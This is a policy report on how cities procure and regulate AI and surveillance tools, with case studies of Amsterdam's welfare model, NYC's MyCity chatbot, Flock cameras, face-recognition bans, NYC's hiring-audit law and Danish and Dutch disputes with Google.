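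More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the 0.56 cutoff was likely too low. This probably caused the extra investigations. Raising the cutoff would have been easy, but it would not have explained the reversed bias. The pilot's design was also flawed because the model completely replaced the caseworkers, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

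Lighthouse Reports calls Amsterdam's project expensive, and MIT Technology Review, in an account the Pulitzer Center also published, describes "a vast amount of time and money". The pilot kept the city from permanently running a system that was no better than its caseworkers. Few buyers of commercial software could have run the same test, because it required error rates for each group, which companies had refused to give several of the American cities. Amsterdam had also accepted in advance that the pilot might fail. In its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, it promised to determine afterwards whether the new way of working was better for residents. Before the trial, a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticized the idea, and getting that criticism cost far less than the pilot.

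### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in September 2023, using Microsoft's cloud service. In 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY found that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash, which a city law forbids. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online with a warning against treating its answers as legal advice.

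Fairly simple testing would probably have caught this. If a chatbot gets 10% of typical questions wrong, a person who tries 30 of them has a 96% chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰). Showing that a chatbot is good takes more questions, about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Testers also have to know the right answers, so they should include the staff who issue licenses and enforce the rules, as well as software engineers.

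The city monitored the chatbot but overstated its accuracy, which the technology office reported as above 95%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had divided by the wrong total, and that the rate per question asked was between 84.8% and 92.7% in August 2025. People asked about 2,200 questions that July and August. At those rates, between 160 and 330 of them would not have received an accurate answer. Of the 70 users who rated a reply, 50 rated it badly. The technology office preferred to divide those 50 by the total number of replies, which gives about 2% but treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

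In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Closing it was easy because nothing else depended on it, but it stayed up for almost two years after the first reports of unlawful advice, until an election and a budget gap led the city to remove it.

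### Flock's cameras

Flock Safety sells police a system that photographs the backs of passing cars and uses AI to record each one's license plate, make, model and color. It has more than 120,000 cameras in the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), and says it works with over 5,000 law enforcement agencies (Hoodline, 2026). An agency can also search images from other places, so the sharing settings matter as much as the cameras, because Flock's customers are buying access to one another's cameras.

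Customers can control what they share, but some have shared more than they knew. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, discovered that a "nationwide" setting had let federal agencies, including the Air Force, search the city's data in violation of state law and the department's own policy. Statewide search was also on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras. Berkeley's police oversight board wrote that Flock had switched on the nationwide setting without telling Mountain View (City of Berkeley, 2026). Mountain View's council voted unanimously in February to end the contract, according to *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026).

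Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, tried stricter settings first. They took the city's data out of the national and statewide searches, shared it with only two local agencies, and cut the time they kept it from 30 days to 14. Residents still dominated the public comments when the council discussed the 36 cameras that December, Michigan Public (2026) reported. One reason for distrust was that, whatever settings the city chose, a term allowed Flock to disclose data to any government or third party if it had a "good faith belief" that this was necessary.

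The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, lists 284 local governments that canceled plate-reader contracts between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026, nearly all of the recent ones with Flock. The list leaves out cities that only changed supplier. It seems to count Newburgh, New York, twice, so the true total may be slightly lower. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that an anti-surveillance group in Oakland counted 214 departures from Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Some of these decisions were largely the result of state action. Plano, Texas, turned its cameras off after the governor told state agencies to stop funding them, and two Florida cities canceled after the state barred the cameras from its roadsides.

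Canceling a contract with Flock is the surest way for a city to take its cameras out of the company's network, but it has much less effect on whether residents are photographed. The city of Newburgh has canceled, but the neighboring town of Newburgh still uses the cameras. Denver and Longmont, Colorado, signed with Flock's competitors, including Axon, which also does business with the Department of Homeland Security. In an NPR story that MPR News republished as *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026), Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that switching merely replaces "one color of camera for another". Englewood, Colorado, rejected both Flock's and Axon's cameras.

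A city that ends its contract with a vendor may not regain full control of its data. Under Berkeley's contract, Flock could keep anonymized versions of the city's data permanently, and a company that bought Flock would receive the data without needing the city's consent.

The departures and the publicity around them coincided with changes to the product. Fortune (2026) reported that Flock switched off its national search for California agencies and added filters to block searches related to immigration, although Santa Cruz's council voted to leave anyway. On August 13, as cancellations peaked, the company introduced new auditing tools (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*). It also shortened the time it keeps data. The American Civil Liberties Union found these changes largely unsatisfying. The changes also apply to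 cities that stayed with Flock and never complained, much as Google's new default will apply to districts that never asked for it.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR in August that he was unconcerned about losing customers because Flock would have added seven times as many as it had lost by the end of the year. He said this before the many cancellations of September and October. He also argued that Flock is more accountable than Axon. *Flock's CEO Says It Has Never Dropped A Police Customer* (Rivers, 2026) reports that he said in October that Flock had never dropped a police customer for misusing its cameras but would do so. Cities that stay with Flock are therefore relying on a penalty it has not yet used.

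When a customer leaves Flock, the company loses that customer's fees and its other customers have fewer images to search. Richmond, Virginia, said it did not renew because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. By contrast, a school district that leaves Google does not make Classroom worse for other districts. Cities can therefore put more pressure on a company that sells a shared network than on one that sells each customer a separate service.

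### Making demands stick

A contract term does little if nobody checks compliance. New York's technology office paid a consulting firm $2.5 million to plan MyCity, under contracts that required detailed project plans and cost estimates. After months of requests, the auditors had seen no evidence that the firm delivered them. The office replied that it had never expected a final plan and that it does hold vendors to account. Mountain View had a policy against sharing its data, backed by state law, but neither helped until someone checked who was searching the data. To enforce a term, a city needs a named employee with access to the logs and time to read them.

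Los Angeles has tried to get better terms by staying out of a contract. Its police department, one of Flock's largest government customers, let its contract lapse in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's chief information officer said it would stay out until a contract settled how Flock handles data, privacy and sharing. The department could wait because it still had access to license plate data from Axon and Motorola. Few cities could do the same with their office software. In six of Johnson and colleagues' interviews, employees described struggling to disable AI features in programs their cities could not do without.

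Many cities don't employ people who can test AI systems. Four of the 19 employees said their cities evaluated AI systems themselves. One of those cities had bought a gunshot detector whose maker supplied no performance results or advice on measuring performance, so the staff created their own metrics. Seven other employees thought evaluation was the seller's responsibility. Relying on sellers would save cities money, but sellers have a reason not to report bad results.

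Consultants can't fully make up for a lack of in-house staff. MyCity employed about 50 vendors and cost more than $100 million. The technology office rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations but agreed that a larger in-house team would have helped. Its budget plan called for 24 new full-time employees to replace 16 consultants. A town with two IT staff can't do that, but it can require a review before anyone uses a new tool, have its own clerks try 30 questions on a chatbot, and refuse contracts longer than a year. Most small cities can't judge bias in a model like Smart Check on their own, because that takes statisticians and data on thousands of cases.

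## Do city bans and audit laws change what happens?

Purchasing terms apply only to the technology a city buys. A city council can also pass a law that restricts AI use by its own agencies or, where the state allows it, by private companies in the city. When police break a city ban, the city has to act against its own staff, while a rule for employers needs inspectors or residents who can sue.

| Law | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Penalty |
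|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's surveillance ordinance and face-recognition ban (2019) | City departments | The city's legislature, and residents through the courts | Refusal of approval; a court order |
| New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools (in force since 2023) | Employers and employment agencies | A city department | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Portland, Oregon's ban on face recognition in places open to the public (in force since 2021) | Private businesses | Anyone harmed, by suing | Damages, or $1,000 a day if that is more |

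These laws have an effect if police, employers and stores use the technology less, or differently, than they would have without them. This is hard to measure because people who break the laws have good reason not to record that they did.

### How a surveillance ordinance works

Face recognition software compares a face in an image or video with a database of known faces and returns possible matches. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major US city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using it (Mehrotra, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, 2019). The ban was part of a broader ordinance on surveillance equipment. MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in* describes similar efforts by cities from California to Massachusetts that were unwilling to wait for Congress.

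Suppose San Francisco's police want microphones that detect gunshots. The 2019 ordinance set out these steps:

1. The department writes a report on what the device does, what it costs and how it could affect residents' rights. It also drafts a policy on who may use the device and how long to keep the data.
2. A city technology committee reviews the draft in public and recommends changes.
3. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, votes on the policy. Until it approves, the department may not buy the device, borrow it or accept it as a gift.
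4. Each year the department publishes a report on how it used the device.
5. A resident who believes the department has broken the rules can notify the city, wait 30 days for it to fix the problem, and then sue for a court order.

The third step covers free products, which ordinary purchasing rules tend to miss. The fourth is weaker because the department reports on itself. New York City relies on similar self-reporting for its annual list of AI tools. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), state auditors were concerned that city agencies decide what to report and that some risk assessments are voluntary.

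San Francisco has loosened both parts of its law. The ban turned out to cover city-issued iPhones, because they unlock by recognizing the owner's face. This was an early case of a local rule conflicting with a feature built into a product the city already used. In December 2019 the supervisors amended the ban to let departments keep such devices. In March 2024 voters approved a measure that lets police use some new surveillance tools for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

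### Asking another department

Police in cities that ban facial recognition have sometimes asked other agencies to run searches for them. San Francisco police did so at least five times after 2019, asking police in neighboring Daly City and a regional intelligence center, and none of the searches succeeded. Police in Austin, Texas, made 13 recorded requests to a neighboring department. Both figures come from a Washington Post investigation described in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said police were using the technology without saying so.

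San Francisco's police are known to have asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches five times in about five years under the city's ban. SFist's *Report SFPD skirting SFs facial recognition ban by just farming requests out* (2024) suggested the ban may have been a sham, but about one request a year is very little for a large police force. The low number probably reflects both the trouble of asking another agency and the risk of being caught. However, that count includes only requests that left a record, and nobody knows how often the police would have used the technology without a ban.

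The wording of a ban affects what counts as a violation. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) compared 17 bans and found that their loopholes varied from city to city. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that a city must also bar its employees from using information from face recognition run by others, or they will ask others to run the searches. San Francisco's ordinance contained that prohibition, which allowed reporters to describe the searches as illegal, but officers requested them anyway.

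### Live alerts in New Orleans

The New Orleans council banned police use of face recognition in December 2020 and replaced the ban with a more permissive ordinance in July 2022. According to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), police had been using the technology for years before the council allowed it. The 2022 ordinance let police use it to look for a particular suspect in a violent crime, but required them to send the image to trained examiners at a state center and report their searches to the council.

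*Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras*, published by The Washington Post in May 2025, revealed that officers had relied on a very different system for two years. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, had more than 200 facial recognition cameras. Its software compared passersby with a list of wanted people and sent possible matches to officers' phones in real time. Bolts, a magazine that covers local politics, reports that the nonprofit chose where to put the cameras, kept the database of suspects and monitored the footage itself.

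An ordinary facial recognition search starts with a crime and a picture of a suspect. A live system checks everyone who walks past against a list of names, so it affects far more people who are not suspected of anything. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that the 2022 ordinance allowed the first but not the second. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that police had used the live system in dozens of arrests since 2023. It was also deployed after the New Year's attack that killed 14 people and after ten people escaped from the city jail.

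Police paused the alerts in April 2025, after the Post began asking questions, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). The ordinance mattered because without it the alerts would have been controversial but hard to call unlawful. But the ordinance's safeguard, the reports to the council, failed to reveal the system for two years, and it took a newspaper to find it.

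The council then considered legalizing the alerts. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes a proposed ordinance that would have authorized police to keep using Project NOLA's system. The council put off a decision in September 2025. The 2022 ordinance bound the police but not Project NOLA, which is a nonprofit. In the NPR story that December, Project NOLA's director was still explaining what kinds of information it passes to law enforcement.

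### Few new bans and some repeals

By the end of 2020, about 18 cities had banned police use of face recognition. Five more passed bans in 2021 and none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. An industry count from May 2024 listed 21 cities or counties with bans, plus the state of Vermont. The counts may use different definitions, but they are consistent with new bans almost stopping after 2021 and a few disappearing. Even if all 21 were municipalities, they would be about one in 900 US municipalities, though they include some large ones.

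Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the retreat from bans to rising crime and lobbying by the companies that make the software. Virginia ended its prohibition on local police use in July 2022, a year after adopting it. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) sees a growing number of governments restricting or dropping police technologies, but its face recognition examples, San Francisco, Boston and Portland, all acted in 2019 or 2020. The recent wave of local action has been against license-plate cameras, which councils can stop by ending a contract.

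### Bans and crime

The evidence on whether bans make policing less effective is thin. In a 2025 conference paper, Kim and Joo found that clearance rates (the share of reported crimes that police consider solved, usually by arresting someone) fell significantly after cities adopted full bans. The fall was about the same across races and genders, which they see as challenging the assumption that the technology is biased.

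Such a fall is hard to attribute to the bans themselves. Most cities adopted them between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's murder also disrupted policing, often in the same cities. The plausible size of a ban's effect also depends on how much police used the technology. Suppose a city has 10,000 reported violent crimes a year and its clearance rate drops from 45% to 43%. The ban could explain the whole drop only if police had been solving about 200 violent crimes a year that they could not have solved without face recognition. By comparison, New Orleans's live system, which scanned streets continuously, contributed to dozens of arrests in two years.

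In a student thesis that used Milwaukee as the comparison city, Gao found no link between police use of face recognition and most types of crime, including homicide and robbery. This does not contradict Kim and Joo, since a tool could help police solve crimes without preventing any. Neither study is strong enough to settle whether a ban leaves more crimes unsolved.

### New York's law on hiring tools

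New York City's Local Law 144 regulates private employers' use of "automated employment decision tools", software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

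The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest gives the "impact ratio", which is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

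A ratio below 0.8 fails the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb federal agencies use to spot possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and what qualities the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for an accommodation, such as one for a disability. But the employer doesn't have to offer other applicants a human reviewer, so for many people the only way to avoid the tool is not to apply.

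Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight an employer gives it. Under the department's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies buy the same résumé-scoring program, the one that gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each needs an audit, while the one that gives the score 30%, the first interview 40% and the second 30% doesn't. Each company decides for itself whether its use is covered. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it also exempts software that searches for people to invite to apply.

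### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied the law about four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking the results and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

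The missing reports do not show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is ignoring the law, does not use such tools, or uses them in a way the law does not cover. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The share of all employers with published audits is probably below 5%, because the sample deliberately included companies already known to have published one. However, the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent by email. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs while keeping them elsewhere. The local law clearly changed how that company used AI, though applicants may not have benefited if the people who replaced the software were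 more biased.

Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including some for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although much of it may fall outside the law. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers erased old results by posting each new audit at the same web address.

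### What the audits left out

In the published audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

Employers have a legal reason not to publish their audits. A published impact ratio of 0.7 could prompt a discrimination lawsuit, while withholding the audit risks only a city fine. Wright and colleagues point out that federal agencies don't shield companies from liability when they publish results under a local law.

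Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a passing ratio of 0.84, and the auditor leaves out 20 more applicants who did not state their sex. In the worst case, all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, so the true rate for women is 42 out of 120, or 0.35, and the ratio is a failing 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that realistic amounts of missing demographic data could often hide such a failure. The department also lets employers pool their data with other companies that use the same tool, so readers may learn little from a published ratio about any one company's hiring.

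### Who checked

In December 2025, the state comptroller, a different official from the city comptroller who audited MyCity, reported on the first two years of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but when state auditors called the city's 311 line to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

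The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some concerning the independence of the companies' auditors or the data those auditors used. The companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers and the ACLU, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply and not those that had published nothing.

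The department blamed a lack of resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told the city council in June 2025 that the department had no expertise in AI, had received no new money for the law, and had not had many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because few applicants can tell that software has rejected them, and those who could would have had trouble getting a call through.

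Even a small chance of being fined might persuade an employer to get an audit. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Assuming an audit costs $10,000, an employer that cared only about money would get one if it saw more than a 1.8% chance of paying the full year's fine. This calculation ignores the risk of a lawsuit over bad results. For a company that had published nothing, though, the chance of paying that fine was probably close to zero.

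### Changes since the audit

The department agreed to adopt ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose consulting firm advises employers on the law, report that the department promised to track complaints and to consult the city's technology office on technical questions. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints. This leaves the biggest gap, employers that publish nothing, largely unchanged.

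The department itself has changed more. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over in 2026, and Mayor Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more investigations that rely on data analysis and advises clients to list their automated hiring tools. The department may use its new resources on other issues first, since it is also pursuing hidden fees, subscriptions and personalized pricing. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) was still warning employers in August 2026 not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. The city council has also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees (New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026)).

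Local Law 144 has had some influence beyond the city. Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, is partly modeled on it and requires employers to tell applicants which tool they use and what data it analyzes. But SB5 leaves out the compulsory bias audit, which was the most original part of New York's law. Instead, it lets courts consider an employer's bias testing as evidence in discrimination cases, which gives companies a reason to test. Illinois took a different approach and, since January 2026, has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended.

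### Portland's ban on private use

Portland, Oregon, passed two face-recognition ordinances in September 2020. One covers city bureaus. The other bars private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public, such as stores, restaurants and hotels. It was the first ban of its kind in the United States. It exempts people unlocking their own phones or work devices, face detection in social media apps, and uses that another law requires. Baltimore later passed a broader ban on private use, but let it expire at the end of 2022.

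Portland stores would find it much harder than New York employers to argue that their city's law does not apply, because Portland's ban applies regardless of how heavily a store relies on a face recognition match. A person harmed by a violation can sue without waiting for a city department to act, and claim $1,000 for each day the violation lasts. New York's Local Law 144 gives job applicants no such right.

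It is hard to find out whether stores in Portland use face recognition. A shopper can see a camera but not whether it is connected to face-recognition software, and the city does not require stores to declare what they use. There appears to be no study of Portland's businesses like the Cornell students' search. A national chain that uses face recognition elsewhere has a strong financial reason to switch it off in Portland, but it is not known how many have done so.

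### Are the laws symbolic?

Those who see local bans and audit laws as symbolic can point out that New Orleans police used face recognition for years without permission, that San Francisco police asked outside agencies to run searches for them, and that some employers decided New York City's Local Law 144 did not apply to them. Many cities banned face recognition when their police used it little or not at all, so they gave up little or nothing. When a rule began to constrain police in New Orleans, officials asked the council to loosen it.

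The other view is that a law can have an effect without being obeyed perfectly. San Francisco's police could still get a search, but they had to ask someone else to run it and risk a scandal. In New Orleans, a reporter's questions were enough to stop the alerts, at least for a time, because an ordinance already restricted them. Without Local Law 144, almost none of the 116 hiring audits would be public, and those audits gave researchers the evidence to criticize the law.

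This second view is stronger for police than for employers. A police department has one chief, answers to a council that can call hearings, and is subject to public-records requests, so a patient journalist can find violations. New York has many employers, and the records that would show a violation are private. For hiring tools, the law has mostly produced information, but too little for job seekers to use. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

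### What separates stronger laws from weaker ones

The most useful feature of a ban or audit law is a clear boundary that the regulated party does not set. Portland's ban has one, but New York's law does not, because its definition depends on how much weight an employer gives a score. New York could remove much of the doubt by requiring every large employer to file a yes-or-no statement on whether it uses automated screening. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law, and the city could investigate a false "no". Companies that use no such software would have more paperwork.

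Records also need to go to someone other than the people they describe. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits in a standard format, with old ones preserved. For police, the equivalent would be an outside check of search logs and messages to other agencies, which might have caught the requests to Daly City and the alerts in New Orleans sooner. A surveillance ordinance also works better if it covers private partners. New Orleans could have barred its officers from accepting alerts from anyone, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposes for searches.

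Requiring employers to act on bad results is harder to get right. If New York banned any tool with an impact ratio below 0.8, employers would have even more reason to hide or manipulate their audits. Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects without setting a number, but someone then has to prove the effect. A city could instead have employers file complete results confidentially with an inspector, who would demand changes where necessary. This would reduce employers' fear of lawsuits, but the public would see less.

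All of these features need staff. New York City's council assigned a consumer protection department to judge bias audits but gave it no money or experts to do so. Four years after the law passed, the state reported on how badly this had worked.

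## What changes when local institutions act together?

New York City's consumer protection department had no AI experts to enforce the hiring law, and most local governments have far fewer staff to spare than New York. Local bodies can make up for some of this lack of staff and expertise by reviewing a product once on everyone's behalf, negotiating with its seller as a group, or copying one another's contracts and rules.

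### Sharing costs and making threats

Institutions that share a review each pay less for it, as in the worked example with three districts. When they negotiate as a group, a company stands to lose more sales by refusing their demands. Suppose a company would have to spend $500,000 to add a switch that turns off an AI feature, and it earns $8,000 in profit from each city over the life of a contract. It can ignore one city that threatens to leave, because adding the switch is profitable only if at least 63 cities would otherwise leave. If the company thinks one in three cities would carry out the threat, at least 188 cities have to threaten to leave.

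So a group's size matters less than what its members have committed to do. This company has more to fear from 63 cities that have agreed to leave together than from several hundred that share advice but renew their contracts as usual.

Getting that commitment is hard. Somebody has to pay for lawyers and technical work, and if the company adds the switch for all its customers, cities that paid nothing get it too. Members may also want different things. New York wanted generative AI out of its elementary and middle schools, while Miami-Dade had arranged to offer Gemini in its high schools. They could agree to demand a switch but would disagree about how to set it.

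### Denmark and Google

In 2019 a father in the Danish municipality of Helsingør complained to Datatilsynet, the country's data protection regulator. A friend had used his eight-year-old son's school computer to post a message on YouTube, which made the boy's name and school visible there, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids data on school laptops* (2024). About half of Denmark's municipalities used Chromebooks for teaching. Allan Frank, who handled the case for the regulator, said that staff had to configure the laptops manually but that most municipalities had handed them out with the standard settings, according to DKNYT's *Brug af Chromebooks overtræder GDPR*. Dozens of municipalities had therefore separately made the same mistake.

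The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of the responsibility on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that only handles the data on the controller's behalf is a "processor". In Danish schools, the municipality is the controller, so it needs a legal basis for everything that happens to its students' data, including anything it lets a supplier do with it.

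On July 14, 2022, the regulator banned Helsingør from using Chromebooks and Google Workspace for Education in its primary schools. The municipality had until August 3 to stop and to delete data it had already transferred, according to Corrales Compagnucci (2024). The ban was to last until Helsingør had proper documentation and had assessed the risks. EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* notes that many of the conclusions would probably apply to other municipalities with the same setup. The regulator confirmed the ban in August and later suspended it while Helsingør worked on the problems. It then gave the same orders to 52 more municipalities. Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* records that KL, the association of Danish municipalities, and its technology company, KOMBIT, represented all 53.

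In January 2024 the regulator ruled that the municipalities had no legal basis for letting Google use students' information to maintain and improve its own products. They had until March 1 to explain how they would comply and until August 1 to do so. The regulator would use their March answers to decide what else they had to fix by August (Datatilsynet, 2024).

KL negotiated with Google for the whole group. That June, Google agreed not to use the data that the municipalities had no right to pass on, according to DKNYT's *KL*. DKNYT's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* reports that the regulator accepted the solution but still wanted clearer contract terms and wanted municipalities to track what happens to the data whenever the contract changes.

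The case continued on January 29, 2026, when the regulator seriously criticized 51 municipalities, this time mainly over subcontractors that Google uses outside the EU. It also warned that any municipality that had not applied the settings KL specified was probably breaking the law. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, reports the regulator's closing observation that the municipalities could have avoided the whole case by assessing the product before they acquired it.

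Google made its concession after 53 of Denmark's 98 municipalities faced the same deadline and had one negotiator. Helsingør, acting alone, had got a ban and no new terms. But unity does not explain the whole difference, because the regulator's order was also more specific in 2024 than in 2022. The order probably did more than any threat to leave could have done, since the municipalities had little wish to leave. University of Copenhagen's *New research warns of digital dependency in primary schools* (2025) describes a study which found that Danish schools had become dependent on Google, and the ruling caused panic among local authorities. The agreement also came five years after the complaint.

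### The Dutch terms

SURF, the technology cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, and SIVON, a purchasing cooperative of Dutch school boards, began with one detailed study of Google Workspace for Education, so that each institution did not have to do its own. The GDPR requires such a study, called a data protection impact assessment, before any risky use of personal data. A single school board would struggle to do one, because it means working out what data the software sends to the company and why.

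The assessment found several high risks in 2021. Many arose because Google treated itself as the controller of metadata (records of who used which function and when), which let it use them for its own purposes. The Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using the software before the next school year unless Google solved the problems. In July 2021 Google agreed to act as a processor for the metadata as well, and to use it only for a short list of purposes in the contract. It later built a version of its Chromebook software on similar terms.

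*Enforcement action improves privacy for children in education* (Hooper, Atabey and Pothong, 2024) credits the Dutch work with improving Google's data practices and policies. It also found that schools still struggle to understand those practices while bearing the burden of complying with the law.

A concession in one country did not automatically apply in others. Two and a half years after the Dutch agreement, the Danish regulator was still ordering municipalities to stop passing data to the same company. Norwegian municipalities have had difficulties too. Norway's data protection authority inspected 50 of them in 2025 and found that schools were using hundreds of digital tools that had not been vetted well enough. Several municipalities told the authority they needed much stronger coordination.

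The Danish and Dutch disputes were about student data, not AI features, but they show that local bodies acting together can change a large company's terms when a regulator is prepared to stop those bodies from using its product. American districts had no such regulator in this year's dispute with Google.

### One privacy agreement for many districts

American school districts share a standard contract on student data, the National Data Privacy Agreement. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of districts and state groups, publishes it for any district to use. The agreement limits what a vendor may do with student data and requires the vendor to report breaches and to delete the data when the contract ends. States can add clauses to meet their own laws.

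The agreement saves work through an attachment called a general offer of privacy terms. Suppose a district with 60,000 students spends two months negotiating with the maker of a math tutor. If the company also signs the general offer, a district with 800 students can get the same privacy terms by countersigning, without a lawyer of its own. The company also saves work because it doesn't have to negotiate with every district separately.

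The small district still has to decide whether the tutor works well, since the agreement covers only privacy. It is also bound by the terms the large district accepted. The first version of the agreement lets a vendor use student data to develop its products after removing identifying details, which matters more now that vendors can train AI on such data. A district that wants to forbid this has to negotiate an extra term, and then it saves much less by using the shared agreement.

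A standard contract also cannot make a company sign. Ithaca's students lost several Google services because Google had not met New York State's standards. The shared standard still mattered because it settled in advance what a district would do if the company refused.

### The GovAI Coalition

The GovAI Coalition is the largest joint effort on AI by American local governments. It began in 2023, when staff in San José, California, asked vendors about privacy and data use and the vendors hesitated to answer. Staff in other cities had the same trouble, so San José called a meeting that November, and about 50 agencies attended, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 government agencies in several countries, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

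The GovAI Coalition's main product is a set of templates that any public body can copy. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (GovAI Coalition, 2024) includes a model AI policy, a plan for dealing with AI failures, and a Vendor Agreement, a contract addendum with ten provisions on matters such as performance, bias, human oversight and auditing. Carnegie Endowment (2024), one of whose authors worked for San José, describes the contract clauses and a form called the AI FactSheet as the two documents critical to reforming how governments buy AI.

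Everett, Washington, used such clauses in a contract it signed in July 2026, agreeing to pay the software company Govstream.ai $460,000 over two years. City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) requires the company to give the city the means to measure its AI's error rates, supply evidence that it manages bias, and let a person override any output. The city may also audit the company's work at no extra cost. These terms are so similar to the coalition's that Everett probably borrowed them. They will have an effect only if someone in Everett checks that the company complies.

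The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a questionnaire for vendors that covers what a system does, how the company trained and tested it, how well it performs, and when it tends to fail. The company also has to list every option a customer can configure, with its default setting, and say whether customers can stay on an older model when it releases a new one. A town clerk who reads the answers would know before buying which features to turn off.

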